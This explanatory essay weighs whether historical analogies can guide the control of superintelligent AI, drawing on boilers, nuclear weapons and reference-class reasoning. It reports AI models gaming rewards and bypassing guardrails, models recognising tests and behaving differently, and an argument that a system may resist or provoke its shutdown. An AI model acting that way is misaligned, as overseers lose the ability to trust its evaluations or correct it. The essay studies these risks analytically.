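# Whether historical analogies can inform the safe control of advanced AI systems

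## What is in dispute

AI companies are trying to build systems that outperform people at nearly all intellectual work, and they already use AI to help build them. Nobody knows whether people could keep such a system under control, and much of the argument relies on comparisons with the past. As models of what might happen, people have offered engineers learning to run nuclear reactors, space agencies losing probes to small faults that no one could reach to repair, and shareholders entrusting their money to managers with aims of their own. They have also pointed to small bands of invaders taking over large empires, and to biological evolution, which favoured whatever helped organisms to reproduce but produced a species that uses contraception. These comparisons suggest different conclusions, and it is not obvious that any of them fits.

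### How an AI model is made

People write ordinary software line by line, so a programmer can, with patience, find the instruction that made a program do something. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, developers instead make today's AI models by "deep learning", in which a program learns patterns from examples. The model is a network of simple processing units arranged in layers, and each connection between units has a strength, called a weight. When the network makes a mistake on a training example, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to improve its performance.

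Training has two main stages. In pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound through the network, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. This gives the model a broad store of information. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. Developers train it further on examples picked for the purpose, and they also use reinforcement learning, in which the training process rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones, making outputs of the rewarded kind more likely. The rewards may be based on human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, on whether the answer is correct.

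At no point does anyone write the model's goals into it as a programmer would write an instruction. Developers choose what to reward, and that choice influences what the model ends up aiming at, but they cannot open the finished model and look up the result. What they have is an enormous set of weights whose inner workings researchers understand poorly. (A "goal" here is whatever the system's behaviour reliably steers towards. The word implies nothing about whether the system has experiences.)

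Developers have to infer a model's goals from its behaviour, and the same behaviour can come from different goals. Suppose the training process rewards a model whenever its code passes a set of tests. A model that aims to write good code will score well, but so will one that aims to pass the tests by any means, and the two may look alike until an opportunity to cheat turns up. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an article for the news site Axios, reported that more capable systems get better at gaming their rewards, even bypassing safety guardrails if that raises the score. Testing a model before release catches some of this gaming. But it has become more common for models to tell a test from real use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence.

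An AI agent is a model plus software that lets it act. The software gives the model tools such as a memory, a web browser and the use of a computer, and the agent plans and carries out many steps towards a goal that a user has stated in ordinary language. This matters for control because an agent may act before anyone checks what it is doing, whereas a person still has to act on a chatbot's bad advice.

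### Superintelligence, control and alignment

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden and colleagues, 2023) places this definition at the centre of its history of the subject. Here, a superintelligence means an AI that clearly outperforms the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. A system that beat every living mathematician but could not plan a business or win an argument would be too narrow to qualify. Bostrom deliberately left open how the system works inside, so any design could qualify.

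Control means keeping an AI's behaviour within what people intend and remaining able to correct or stop it. The term covers any means of doing this, such as filtering the AI's outputs, using a second program that monitors it, running it on a computer with no internet connection, or having an off switch.

Alignment is the part of control that works by making the AI's own goals match what its developers intend. Burden and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any system that behaves according to the values of some person, institution or humanity as a whole. The narrower sense is more useful here because it distinguishes an AI that would do harm if barriers didn't stop it from an aligned AI, which would behave well without them. The first is under control but not aligned, and the two call for different precautions.

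The separation isn't perfectly clean. An off switch is a piece of hardware, but whether it works depends partly on the system's goals. Burden and colleagues describe an argument by the AI researcher Nate Soares and co-authors about a system that chooses whatever action scores highest on a numerical measure of value. Its designers must assign a value to being switched off. If they set it too low, the system has a reason to prevent anyone from using the switch. If they set it too high, the system has a reason to provoke people into using it. If they make the system indifferent, it has an incentive to take large risks and to force a shutdown whenever the outcome is less than excellent.

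### What AI can do at the end of 2026

AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, rates the difficulty of a task by how long a human expert would need for it. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported in March that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded about half the time at software tasks of around 12 human hours, up from about five hours for its predecessor, released two and a half months earlier. The uncertainty is large (the 95% interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours), because METR had few very long tasks and the model could already do most of the ones it had. Anthropic has built stronger models since.

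Results from day-to-day research are less clear. *Research acceleration* (2026), published by OpenAI in September, announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In November OpenAI published success rates, which The Rundown AI reported in *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. In March the rates were 23% and 13%. Some of the increase may come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate.

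The two OpenAI statements are compatible, because a system can complete some tasks that take several days and still fail at most tasks that take an afternoon. "A day or more" is best read as describing what agents can do when the work is well specified, which doesn't guarantee success on any given task. People also still take part in AI research. METR (2026) evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

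Mills reported that Anthropic and OpenAI hold unreleased models far more powerful than any they have put on sale, and that an Anthropic mathematician used one of them to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years. More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates told Mills that many employees no longer believe such models can be released safely. Mills does not name these people, so outsiders cannot assess their accounts individually. However, the article states that the internal models do not yet far surpass human intellect in virtually every field, so there is no superintelligence in public or, as far as anyone has reported, in private.

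### Why people consult past cases

A system that doesn't exist yet can't be studied directly, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists modelling exercises, laboratory studies under controlled conditions, and theoretical analysis as the usual sources of evidence on risks from future capabilities.

Experiments on present models give real observations, but of weaker systems, and people disagree about whether the results would hold for much stronger ones. Even for present models, performance in tests before release does not reliably predict what happens in use.

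Theory has a different weakness, since its conclusions are only as good as its assumptions. Much early work treated a future AI as an agent that always picks the action with the highest expected value. Burden and colleagues object that humans, the most generally intelligent species known, do not obviously behave that way. The Soares argument about the off switch assumes such an agent, so a reader who doubts the assumption has reason to doubt how widely the argument applies.

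Unlike theory and laboratory work, past cases show what happened when people faced something powerful and unfamiliar and the stakes were real. But none of these cases involved a superintelligence.

Governments deciding whether to wait for better evidence face what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may adopt measures that are ineffective or harmful, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave their societies exposed. Anyone who has to decide now will use whatever bears on the question, including history.

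### Three claims

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Soares, its president, claim that there is no precedent for controlling a rapidly self-improving AI. Such an AI would do the research that produces its own more capable successors. *Won't AI differ from all the historical precedents?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers "Yes". They still allow that analogies apply in narrow ways, and they use some themselves. Adler notes in a review that the book uses space probes and nuclear reactors to show how hard it is to get an ambitious project right on the first attempt.

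Another claim is that analogies from technologies, institutions and living things can still teach something. In military studies, for example, the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* argues that policymakers who deal with AI and strategic stability will still find much of value in Cold War writing on nuclear deterrence, provided they read it critically and keep in mind the differences between the two technologies. That claim is about relations between armed states, and it could be right even if Cold War thinking had nothing to offer on controlling a superintelligence.

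The two positions are closer than they sound, because something with no precedent as a whole can still share particular features with older things. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a few features carry over and that these mostly give grounds for alarm. Their opponents think that more features carry over, or different ones. The two sides therefore disagree about which features of a past case produced its outcome and whether AI shares them, which has to be worked out case by case.

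The remaining claim is that people can learn to control AI by trial and error, as they did with earlier machines, by building a version, finding out why it fails and building a better one. Steam boilers and aircraft became safer in this way, after many accidents. OpenAI comes close to this position when it says it aims to build an automated AI researcher that works on deep learning and alignment under human supervision, "enabling iterative improvements". It adds that rapid self-improvement should not necessarily be pursued, and that the decision to go ahead must depend on the ability to preserve human control.

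Yudkowsky and Soares reject the trial-and-error claim for superintelligence because they think humanity "only gets one shot" at it. A reviewer in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called their book's central thesis unproven. The reviewer's open questions include what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman AI. If a first failure with a superintelligence would be final, all the learning has to happen during that period, on weaker systems whose failures people can survive.

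Appealing to earlier machines is itself an argument from past cases. Someone who believes that history has no bearing on AI cannot treat aviation's safety record as reassuring or a lost space probe as a warning.

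## What an argument from past cases can show

People usually argue from a past case by analogy. They start with a known case, the source, which has certain features and turned out a certain way. The target, a case nobody can observe yet, shares some of those features, so they conclude that it will probably turn out the same way.

The conclusion of an argument from past cases can be false even when its premises are true. Some arguments of this form are still very good and others are worthless, and you can't tell which are which from the form alone.

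### Likeness and cause

In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have inhabitants. Like Earth, they orbit the sun, get their light from it, and turn on an axis, and several have moons. Earth has living things, so Reid thought it "not unreasonable" to suppose that the others do too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* uses this as an example of an analogy that gives its conclusion very weak support.

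The philosopher Mary Hesse's 1966 account of analogy helps show what is wrong with Reid's argument. Hesse wrote an analogy as a table, with the source in one column and the target in the other. Similarities between the cases run across the table ("horizontal relations"), while relations within a case, such as one feature causing another, run down it ("vertical relations"). Reid listed many similarities but never explained how having a moon, or turning on an axis, helps to produce life on Earth. For Hesse, a scientific analogy needs a causal relation of that sort in the source. It also fails if people already know that the target lacks the features essential to that relation.

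Counting similarities is not enough to judge an argument from past cases. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as", applied to swans, follows the same logical rules as "has the same length as", applied to lines. Swans of the same colour tend to gather in groups, but that is no reason to expect lines of equal length to do so. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) defines an analogy as the same system of relations holding across different things, whether or not they look alike. This is a better guide than surface resemblance, but a closer match can still weaken an argument. For example, biologists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which gives some reason to think that Mars could support life. Mars today is very cold, so it resembles Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did. But cold works against life, so the extra resemblance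 makes life on Mars less likely.

The philosopher Paul Bartha proposed two tests for arguments by analogy in 2010. First, the person making the argument must state how the shared features are linked to the outcome in the source case. Second, the target case must have no known difference that breaks this link. A difference is relevant only if it removes the cause of the outcome seen in the source, and all other differences can be ignored, however many there are. For example, a square encloses the most area of any rectangle with a given perimeter, so it is reasonable to guess that a cube encloses the most volume of any box with a given surface area. Boxes differ from rectangles in many ways, but a critic of that guess has to find a step in the proof about rectangles that has no counterpart for boxes.

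The link needn't always be a known cause. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory, including its colour, its crooked path and its power to melt metals. Pointed metal attracts electricity in the laboratory, so Franklin guessed that it would attract lightning too. He was right, although he knew of no mechanism connecting the twelve properties to the thirteenth. But he concluded only that somebody should do the experiment. An analogy can give a reason to investigate an idea without giving much reason to believe it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recommends separating the two kinds of support. Separating them is harder with superintelligence because nobody can run the experiment yet, so people can easily treat a suggestion that deserved investigation as a finding.

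### A worked example: exploding boilers

Steam boilers are a good test case because people counted the explosions, and because writers on computing have already drawn lessons from them. In the early 1990s the computer scientist Nancy Leveson compared boilers with software that controls dangerous machinery, in an article reprinted in the IEEE's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021). *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law-review note, uses American steamboat law to criticise S.B. 1047, a California bill on advanced AI that the governor vetoed in 2024.

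James Watt's engines ran on steam at 5 to 15 pounds per square inch, and he opposed higher pressures because he expected explosions. After his patent expired in 1800, rivals built high-pressure engines, and explosions followed. The US Commissioner of Patents estimated that 233 steamboat explosions between 1816 and 1848 killed 2,562 people. Engineers added valves to release excess steam and lead plugs meant to melt if the boiler overheated. Leveson writes that explosions kept increasing anyway, partly because engineers didn't understand what happened inside a boiler and partly because owners could get more work done by overriding the devices. The historian Bartrip writes in *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* that it was not unusual for people in Britain to put bricks on a safety valve to raise the pressure.

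The US Congress took three attempts to regulate steamboats. An act of 1838 required inspectors to ensure boilers were safe, but it didn't define "safe", and standards varied between inspectors. An act of 1852 listed the permitted boiler materials, required a pressure test with water, and introduced licences for pilots and engineers. But enforcement remained local, and in 1865 a badly repaired boiler exploded on the overloaded *Sultana*, killing more than 1,700 people. In 1871 Congress set up a national inspection service.

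None of this covered boilers on land. In 1880, 170 American boilers exploded and killed 259 people, according to an insurer's records printed in 1881 in Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*. (*The True Harnessing of Steam*, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), gives 159 explosions for that year, so the counts are approximate.) In 1905 boilers killed 383 people in the United States. One explosion that year, at a shoe factory in Massachusetts, killed 58 and caused a public outcry, as Design World recounts. ASME published a comprehensive code for building, inspecting and testing boilers in 1914–15. In the ten years ending around 2001, boilers and other pressure vessels killed 127 people in all of North America, or fewer than 13 a year, according to ACHR News' *Boiler Accident Reports*.

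Bartha's first test applies here to the usual account of how boiler codes saved lives. In that account, investigators work out why boilers burst, engineers turn the cause into something measurable, such as the pressure a boiler can withstand, and a code sets a limit on it. An inspector with the power to shut the boiler down then checks that it stays within the limit. The Franklin Institute in Philadelphia investigated the causes in a six-year study, with federal money for the apparatus. The failure of the 1838 act fits this account, because inspectors had no limits to check. The *Sultana* explosion also fits, because limits existed but enforcement had broken down.

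The British record fits less well. Leveson attributes the fall in British deaths to the enforcement of high standards late in the century, but Bartrip found no compulsory inspection to enforce them for boilers on land. Explosions killed an average of 71 people a year in the 1860s and about 41 a year from 1878 to 1885, although many more boilers were in use by then. Parliament passed the Boiler Explosions Act in 1882, after deaths had peaked, and it only required owners to report explosions so that officials could hold inquiries. Private inspectors covered fewer than a fifth of boilers in 1870. Bartrip calls the decline difficult to explain and suggests several possible causes, including steel in place of wrought iron, private inspection, better medical care and a law that made employers liable for injuries.

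So the link exists, but it is looser than the American story suggests. Better materials and better understanding may have done much of the work, and the codes brought that knowledge to owners who would otherwise have ignored it. (The drop from 383 deaths to 13 also spans most of a century in which electric motors replaced steam engines in factories, so the code can't take all the credit for that either.)

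The second test requires a search for differences that would break the link. A Hesse-style table helps.

| | Steam boilers | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial pressure | Steamboats raced for passengers | Companies race to release models |
| Understanding of failures at the start | Poor | Poor |
| Harm from one failure | Local: about 11 deaths per steamboat explosion | Mostly local so far; possibly worldwide with a superintelligence |
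| Behaviour during inspection | The same as in service | Sometimes different, because models can often recognise a test |
| Time between designs | Years or decades | Months |

People can deal with the difficulty in the last row. S.B. 1047 would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* cites a projection that the cost of that much computing would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million in 2029, at which point the bill would have exempted the models it was meant to cover. An agency that can revise its own rules, like the one Congress created in 1871, could keep up with such changes better than a statute can.

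The two rows above it are more serious. A boiler that holds under test pressure will hold at the same pressure the next day, unless it has corroded or someone has tampered with it. Passing a test means less for an AI system that behaves well because it has recognised the test. Learning from wrecks also requires survivors to examine them. Leveson noticed a similar problem even with ordinary software, which people were using to control systems so destructive that a few accidents might be disastrous. One of Leveson's remedies was to keep the programs simple. Ontario Hydro did this with a reactor shutdown system of about 6,000 lines, which engineers could check thoroughly, but nobody knows how to make a frontier AI model that simple.

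The boiler analogy therefore supports detailed, enforceable standards for the AI products people use now, which fail often but seldom catastrophically. It gives much less support to the idea that standards would make a superintelligence safe, because lessons learned from weaker systems would have to hold for the stronger one. Boilers provide no evidence about how far those lessons would transfer.

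### Metaphors, possibility proofs and base rates

Many comparisons of AI to other things lack the structure that Bartha's tests examine. Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI law, collected 55 of them in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, among them a brain, an alien, a mirror, a slave, a weapon and "the new electricity". Maas uses "metaphor" and "analogy" more or less interchangeably, on the grounds that people process them in similar ways. It's better to separate them when judging evidence. Someone who calls AI an alien has suggested a way of looking at it, but hasn't yet named an outcome in one case or given a reason to expect it in another.

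Metaphors influence decisions. In a 2011 experiment that Maas describes, people who read about crime as a "beast" tended to recommend tougher policing, while those who read about it as a "virus" gave more weight to measures like those used in public health. The effect was limited, since most people in both groups favored law and order, though the majority was smaller in the "virus" group. The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* gives a larger example from Maas's work. The American armed forces' use of the word "cyberspace" presented the internet as a place to fight, alongside land, sea, air and space, which helped to justify a military command for it. Calling AI a "product" similarly brings in product-safety law, which does little to address dangers that arise while a company is still developing a model.

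One case is enough to prove that something is possible. Birds showed that something heavier than air can fly, and the fact that aeroplanes don't flap doesn't affect that conclusion. Similarly, one well-documented case of people making a dangerous machine safe disproves the claim that this never happens. It doesn't show how often it happens, or whether the method would work on a different machine.

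Answering "how often" requires a base rate, which is the frequency of an outcome within a set of past cases, called the reference class. Base rates are attractive because people can use them without knowing the causes. An insurer, for example, can price fire cover without a theory of combustion. But somebody has to be able to recognise and count the cases. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) compare AI with medicine, where doctors can identify liver damage from a new drug, record it and add up the cases. They argue that many of the possible harms from the most advanced AI have not happened and that nobody has thought of some of them, so analysts can't even list the events to count.

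### What a poor match is still good for

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics often dismiss comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons because AI is mostly software, is built by private companies, and has uses throughout the economy. Hatz argues that this criticism misses much of how these works use the comparison.

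Writers on AI borrow vocabulary from the history of nuclear weapons. Cold War strategists developed precise terms for deterrence and stability, which writers on AI can use to say exactly where a rivalry over AI would differ. They also look for warnings, such as Toby Ord's observation that Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project, which counts against any plan that relies on keeping AI research secret. Some also use the history to widen the range of policies that people will discuss. In the 1940s governments seriously considered handing atomic energy to an international body, which makes a similar proposal for AI harder to dismiss.

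Hatz is right that none of these uses requires a close match, but Bartha's tests apply to some more than others. Borrowing vocabulary from a past case involves no prediction, and neither does recalling that governments once discussed a radical idea. Their discussion is no evidence that the idea would work, and in this case they never adopted it. A warning does involve a prediction, so it needs a causal link like any other prediction. The warning about spies looks sound because its causal link, that valuable secrets attract people who want to steal them, doesn't depend on anything peculiar to uranium.

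Hatz also counts it as a useful lesson when researchers find that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. It is useful, but it takes as much causal knowledge as a positive lesson, because researchers must know why the policy worked and what relevant difference would make it fail for AI. The review's sample also calls for some caution, because Hatz selected works by researchers who set out to learn from the nuclear case and were therefore likely to find the comparison useful. These researchers acknowledge other limits: there was only one nuclear age, nobody can rerun it with a different policy, and the surviving records may be biased.

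### How officials have misused history

Richard Neustadt and Ernest May taught history to government officials at Harvard, and their book *Thinking in Time* (1986) offers a procedure for people who must decide quickly. Before looking at any precedent, the decision-makers write down what is known about the present situation, what is unclear and what they are presuming. Then they list how each precedent that has come to mind resembles the present and how it differs. They draw a lesson only after making these lists.

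One case is the swine flu affair of 1976. A soldier died of the disease at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and the virus appeared to be related to the one behind the 1918 pandemic. President Gerald Ford announced a programme to vaccinate the whole country. More than 40 million people were vaccinated, but no pandemic came, and officials suspended the programme in December after some recipients developed a paralysing nerve disorder. If officials had listed the differences between 1976 and 1918, they would have included two important ones: doctors now had antibiotics for the pneumonia that often follows flu, and nobody had found the virus spreading outside the base. Vaccination might still have looked prudent, but officials might have stockpiled the vaccine and waited.

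A list of what is known, unclear and presumed about superintelligence would have fairly few entries under "known". Developers train models instead of writing them line by line, and AI already helps with AI research. It is unclear whether present alignment methods would work on a much stronger system. Some people presume that a first failure would be final, and others that smaller failures will give plenty of warning. Each side tends to treat its own presumption as known and to choose precedents that fit it.

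Yuen Foong Khong's *Analogies at War* (1992) examines how President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers decided to send American ground troops to Vietnam in 1965. Khong found that they used analogies to work out what kind of conflict they faced, what was at stake and which options might succeed, not just to justify a decision they had already made. The most influential analogy was with the Korean War, in which American troops had stopped an invasion from the north. It suggested that intervention would work but should stay limited, because China had entered that war when American forces advanced too far.

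George Ball, a senior State Department official, pointed out the differences between Korea and Vietnam. In Korea the United States had a United Nations mandate and a reasonably stable government to defend, and the enemy had sent a conventional army over a border. South Vietnam had a succession of weak governments and an insurgency. Ball thought the French defeat in Vietnam in 1954 was the better precedent, but he lost the argument. Khong's psychological explanation is that people pick the precedent that comes to mind most easily, often because it looks similar on the surface, and then discount evidence that doesn't fit it. For Johnson's advisers that precedent was Korea, a war many of them remembered from their own careers.

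Khong chose to study a decision that ended badly, so his book can't show how often analogies mislead governments. It does show that Ball's objections had little effect once officials had accepted the comparison with Korea, which is a good reason to write down the differences between two cases before relying on the analogy.

### Which cases to count

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman described working with colleagues on a textbook for a school curriculum, which they guessed would take about two more years. He then asked one of them, an expert on curricula, how other teams had done. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and took another eight years. Kahneman called an estimate based on the details of one's own project the "inside view" and an estimate based on the record of similar projects the "outside view".

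The economist Robin Hanson applied the outside view to AI in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky. His reference class was the great accelerations in economic growth that came with farming and then industry, and he used their sizes to estimate how large the next one might be. Yudkowsky objected that the outside view works when the new case comes from the same causal process as the old ones. For example, a student whose last ten essays were late is likely to hand in the next one late. He argued that a machine that redesigns its own intelligence resembles farming and industry only on the surface, so their record can't be used to predict what such a machine will do.

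This is Bartha's first test applied to statistics, and the principle is hard to dispute. But Hanson replied that every comparison ignores some details and keeps others, and that the safest comparisons to rely on are those that have already proved useful in many past cases. A new theory of how intelligence improves itself has no such record. On this view, an untested causal explanation may be less useful than a crude average that has been tested.

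In a 2021 essay, *Taboo "Outside View"*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, complained that people were using "outside view" for too many things, including drawing analogies, extending trend lines, deferring to experts and even distrusting anything that sounded strange. Good evidence shows that counting similar cases improves some kinds of forecasts, but it doesn't show that these other practices do. Kokotajlo recommended dropping the term and naming the method used. That would help with arguments about AI, where people often say they are "taking the outside view" when they have drawn only one analogy.

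Even careful counting leaves the class to choose, and a bit of arithmetic shows how much depends on it. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that something will happen next time, given that it has happened $k$ times in $n$ trials:

$$\frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

The rule assumes that, before any trials, every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ trials without the event is $(1-p)^n$. Averaging $p$ with those chances as weights gives $1/(n+2)$, which is one half when there have been no trials.

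| Reference class | Record | Estimate for the next case |
|---|---|---|
| Major technologies, counted by whether they caused human extinction | 0 in 100 | 1 in 102, about 1% |
| Technologies that might kill most of humanity (nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens) | 0 in 2 | 1 in 4, or 25% |
| First orbital rockets of new American companies, 2006 to January 2025, counted by whether the first launch failed | 7 in 8 | 8 in 10, or 80% |

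The 100 in the first row is a round number for illustration. History has no set division into technologies, and someone who counts 1,000 of them gets 1 in 1,002. The absence of extinctions also doesn't prove that the risk is as low as 1%. If each technology had carried a 2% chance of extinction, humanity would still have had about a 13% chance of surviving all 100. The 25% in the second row mostly reflects Laplace's starting assumption, because two cases are too few to shift it much.

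Seven of the eight rockets in the third row failed to reach orbit on their first attempt: SpaceX's Falcon 1, Rocket Lab's Electron, Virgin Orbit's LauncherOne, Astra's Rocket 3, Firefly's Alpha, ABL's RS1 and Relativity's Terran 1. The eighth, Blue Origin's New Glenn, succeeded. Experienced builders do better. NASA's Space Launch System, United Launch Alliance's Vulcan and Europe's Ariane 6 all reached orbit on their first attempt, although Japan's H3 did not. To use these figures, a forecaster has to decide whether an AI company facing its first superintelligence is more like a new rocket firm or an experienced one. That depends on how much the company's experience with weaker models helps, so the forecaster still has to answer the causal question.

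The rows also measure different things. A company whose launch fails usually loses a rocket, and most of these companies flew again. An 80% chance that a first attempt at aligning a superintelligence falls short would be an 80% chance of extinction only if every such failure were fatal, which would need a separate argument.

### What the record leaves out

All of these methods depend on the known past cases being a fair sample, and often they aren't. The explosion of the steamboat *Moselle* in 1838 and the burning of the *Henry Clay* in 1852 became national news in the United States, and Congress legislated after each. Because safe voyages didn't make the news, someone who collects precedents from memory will find too many disasters, and will also miss failures too small for anyone to report. Bartrip notes that the British explosion figures for the first half of the nineteenth century are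 almost certainly far too low. Part of the rise from 2 recorded explosions in the first decade to 483 in the 1860s must come from better record-keeping.

The opposite error is to infer future risks only from past experience, which Carpenter and colleagues call the "Lucretius problem." The worst flood on record, for example, exceeded every flood recorded before it. A regulator who reasoned this way about AI would prepare only for more of the chatbot errors and cyberattacks that have already occurred.

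Historical records cannot include human extinction, because no one would survive to record it. Imagine 1,000 planets, each of which develops 100 dangerous technologies. About 366 planets survive if each technology carries a 1% risk of extinction, and about six survive if the risk is 5%. In both cases, historians on the surviving planets find 100 technologies and no extinctions in their past. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this effect the "anthropic shadow" in a 2010 paper and argued that it leads people to underestimate such risks.

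The philosopher Teruji Thomas disputed the correction in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), arguing that survival is still evidence of safety. If people were much more likely to be alive if the risk was low, the fact that they are alive gives them some reason to think it was low. If Thomas is right, the first row of the table doesn't need this correction, though its other problems remain. If Ćirković and colleagues are right, a clean record is much weaker evidence about the risk than Laplace's rule implies.

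Near misses offer a partial way around the dispute. A near miss is a failure that caused little harm but could have caused much more, so people survive to describe it. If near misses and catastrophes have the same causes, even survivors' histories of a dangerous technology should include many near misses. This only works for technologies that tend to have minor failures before catastrophic ones.

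## The claim that a self-improving AI has no precedent

Yudkowsky and Soares hold that AI will differ from every historical precedent, and hardly anyone denies it. People disagree about what follows. Set out in steps, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. A superintelligent AI would have features that no technology under human control has ever had.
2. The methods people used to control earlier technologies worked only because those technologies lacked these features.
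3. So the success of those methods gives no assurance that people could control a superintelligence.

The conclusion would remove aviation's safety record as a reason for optimism, but it wouldn't by itself be a reason to expect disaster. Yudkowsky and Soares base that expectation on other arguments, including the claim that humanity gets only one chance.

A list of new features is enough to establish premise 1. Premise 2 is harder because it is about why the old methods worked, and it could be true of some methods but not others.

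### Ten differences from nuclear weapons

On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares list ten differences that would make superintelligence harder to manage than nuclear weapons. Two concern planning. A nuclear weapon isn't smarter than humanity and has no plans, so the country that builds one owns it, and its scientists needn't worry that it will start to object to being owned. Premise 2 looks strong here. A pressure test works because a boiler can't behave better while the inspector is watching, and a lock on a warhead only has to keep people out. But people do control other planners, such as employees and soldiers. Geoffrey Hinton's remark that less intelligent things rarely control more intelligent ones is about control of this kind.

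Nuclear weapons also differ from AI in how they are copied and how fast their numbers grow. They don't replicate or improve themselves. They are hard to make, and a laboratory that builds one can't deploy 100,000 copies a week later. Venture-backed companies don't multiply the world's stockpile by ten every year. Copying undermines any method of control that relies on counting and guarding a small number of large objects, but it has precedents. Viruses copy themselves, and laboratories mostly manage to contain them, partly because viruses don't plan escapes.

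AI also differs from nuclear weapons in how well scientists understand it. Physicists can estimate a bomb's yield before anyone assembles it, and they know how concentrated its fissile material must be for a chain reaction to start. Nobody can make comparable predictions about an AI model. But nuclear physics is a mature science, and even so it has surprised its experts. The Castle Bravo test in 1954 released about two and a half times the predicted energy. Early boiler engineers also understood their machines poorly. Such ignorance is common in young technologies, and it is a decisive difference only if AI becomes dangerous before people understand it.

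Two of the differences between nuclear weapons and AI concern opinion. Physicists agree that nuclear weapons kill people, and world leaders treat nuclear war as a real possibility that they must avoid, whereas AI experts are divided. This fairly describes a political problem, but opinions about AI can change, unlike its physics. By late 2026 there were signs of change, including White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

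The remaining difference is that most realistic nuclear wars would leave survivors to rebuild, which bears on whether there is only one chance.

Yudkowsky and Soares also grant that AI could be easier to make safe than a reactor in two respects. First, developers can ask AI to help with alignment, whereas nobody could ask a reactor to help with reactor safety. They expect little from this, because people have no good way to evaluate proposed solutions, so the helper would already have to be very capable and very well aligned. Second, engineers must accept the physics of a reactor, whereas people who fully understood AI could make many choices about how it thinks. Nobody is close to understanding it that well. Still, a feature without precedent can help, so anyone who says that history offers no guide has to admit that it can't show whether AI will be harder or easier to make safe.

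### Three meanings of "unprecedented"

A technology may have a feature that nothing before it had and still be covered in part by older safety methods. For example, a nuclear reactor goes on producing a lot of heat for days after its operators shut it down, which no coal-fired plant does, so engineers had to invent emergency cooling. But a reactor also has a pressurized steel vessel, and steel bursts for the same reasons whatever heats the water inside, so in 1963 ASME extended its boiler code to nuclear vessels.

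"Unprecedented" can also mean that familiar features occur together for the first time. A computer worm copies itself, a chess program plans, and a company improves its own working methods. An AI that did all three would be a new combination. A combination can be dangerous even when its parts are not. For example, a virus that could study the building containing it would pose a different problem from an ordinary virus. But showing that a combination is dangerous requires explaining how its features interact, not just pointing out that they have never occurred together.

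Finally, a change may disable the mechanism that made control work. In the 1940s, bacteria that made an enzyme that destroys penicillin spread through hospitals. They resembled the older strains in nearly every other way, but penicillin's earlier successes gave doctors no reason to expect it to work against them. Such a change is a relevant difference in the sense used above, and it is what premise 2 requires. It has little to do with how strange the new thing is.

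Separating these meanings helps with the most common objection, that every technology was new once. It came up in the LessWrong discussion *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*. One participant argued that nobody has experience of developing a human-level AI, that the same is true of any new technology, and that people can draw whatever lesson they like from history by picking the right technology. Another agreed that such an AI would be unprecedented but thought it wild to conclude that history has nothing to teach.

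Newness alone does not make historical lessons useless. Engineers learned a great deal about reactor vessels from boilers, even though reactors were new. A stronger argument is that self-improving AI may lack the conditions that let people bring earlier technologies under control. All of those technologies stayed the same while people tested them and changed only when people redesigned them. A self-improving AI might change during testing and without anyone redesigning it, so even a long list of earlier successes is weak evidence about whether it can be controlled.

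While planning threatens testing, self-improvement threatens the time between one version and the next, which people have relied on, usually without noticing. American steamboat law took 33 years, from 1838 to 1871, to establish a national inspection service. Thousands of people died because it moved so slowly, but the boilers of 1871 were still recognisably the same kind of machine as those of 1838. Whether AI would leave people a comparable interval depends on how fast it could improve itself.

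### From Good's machine to a growth model

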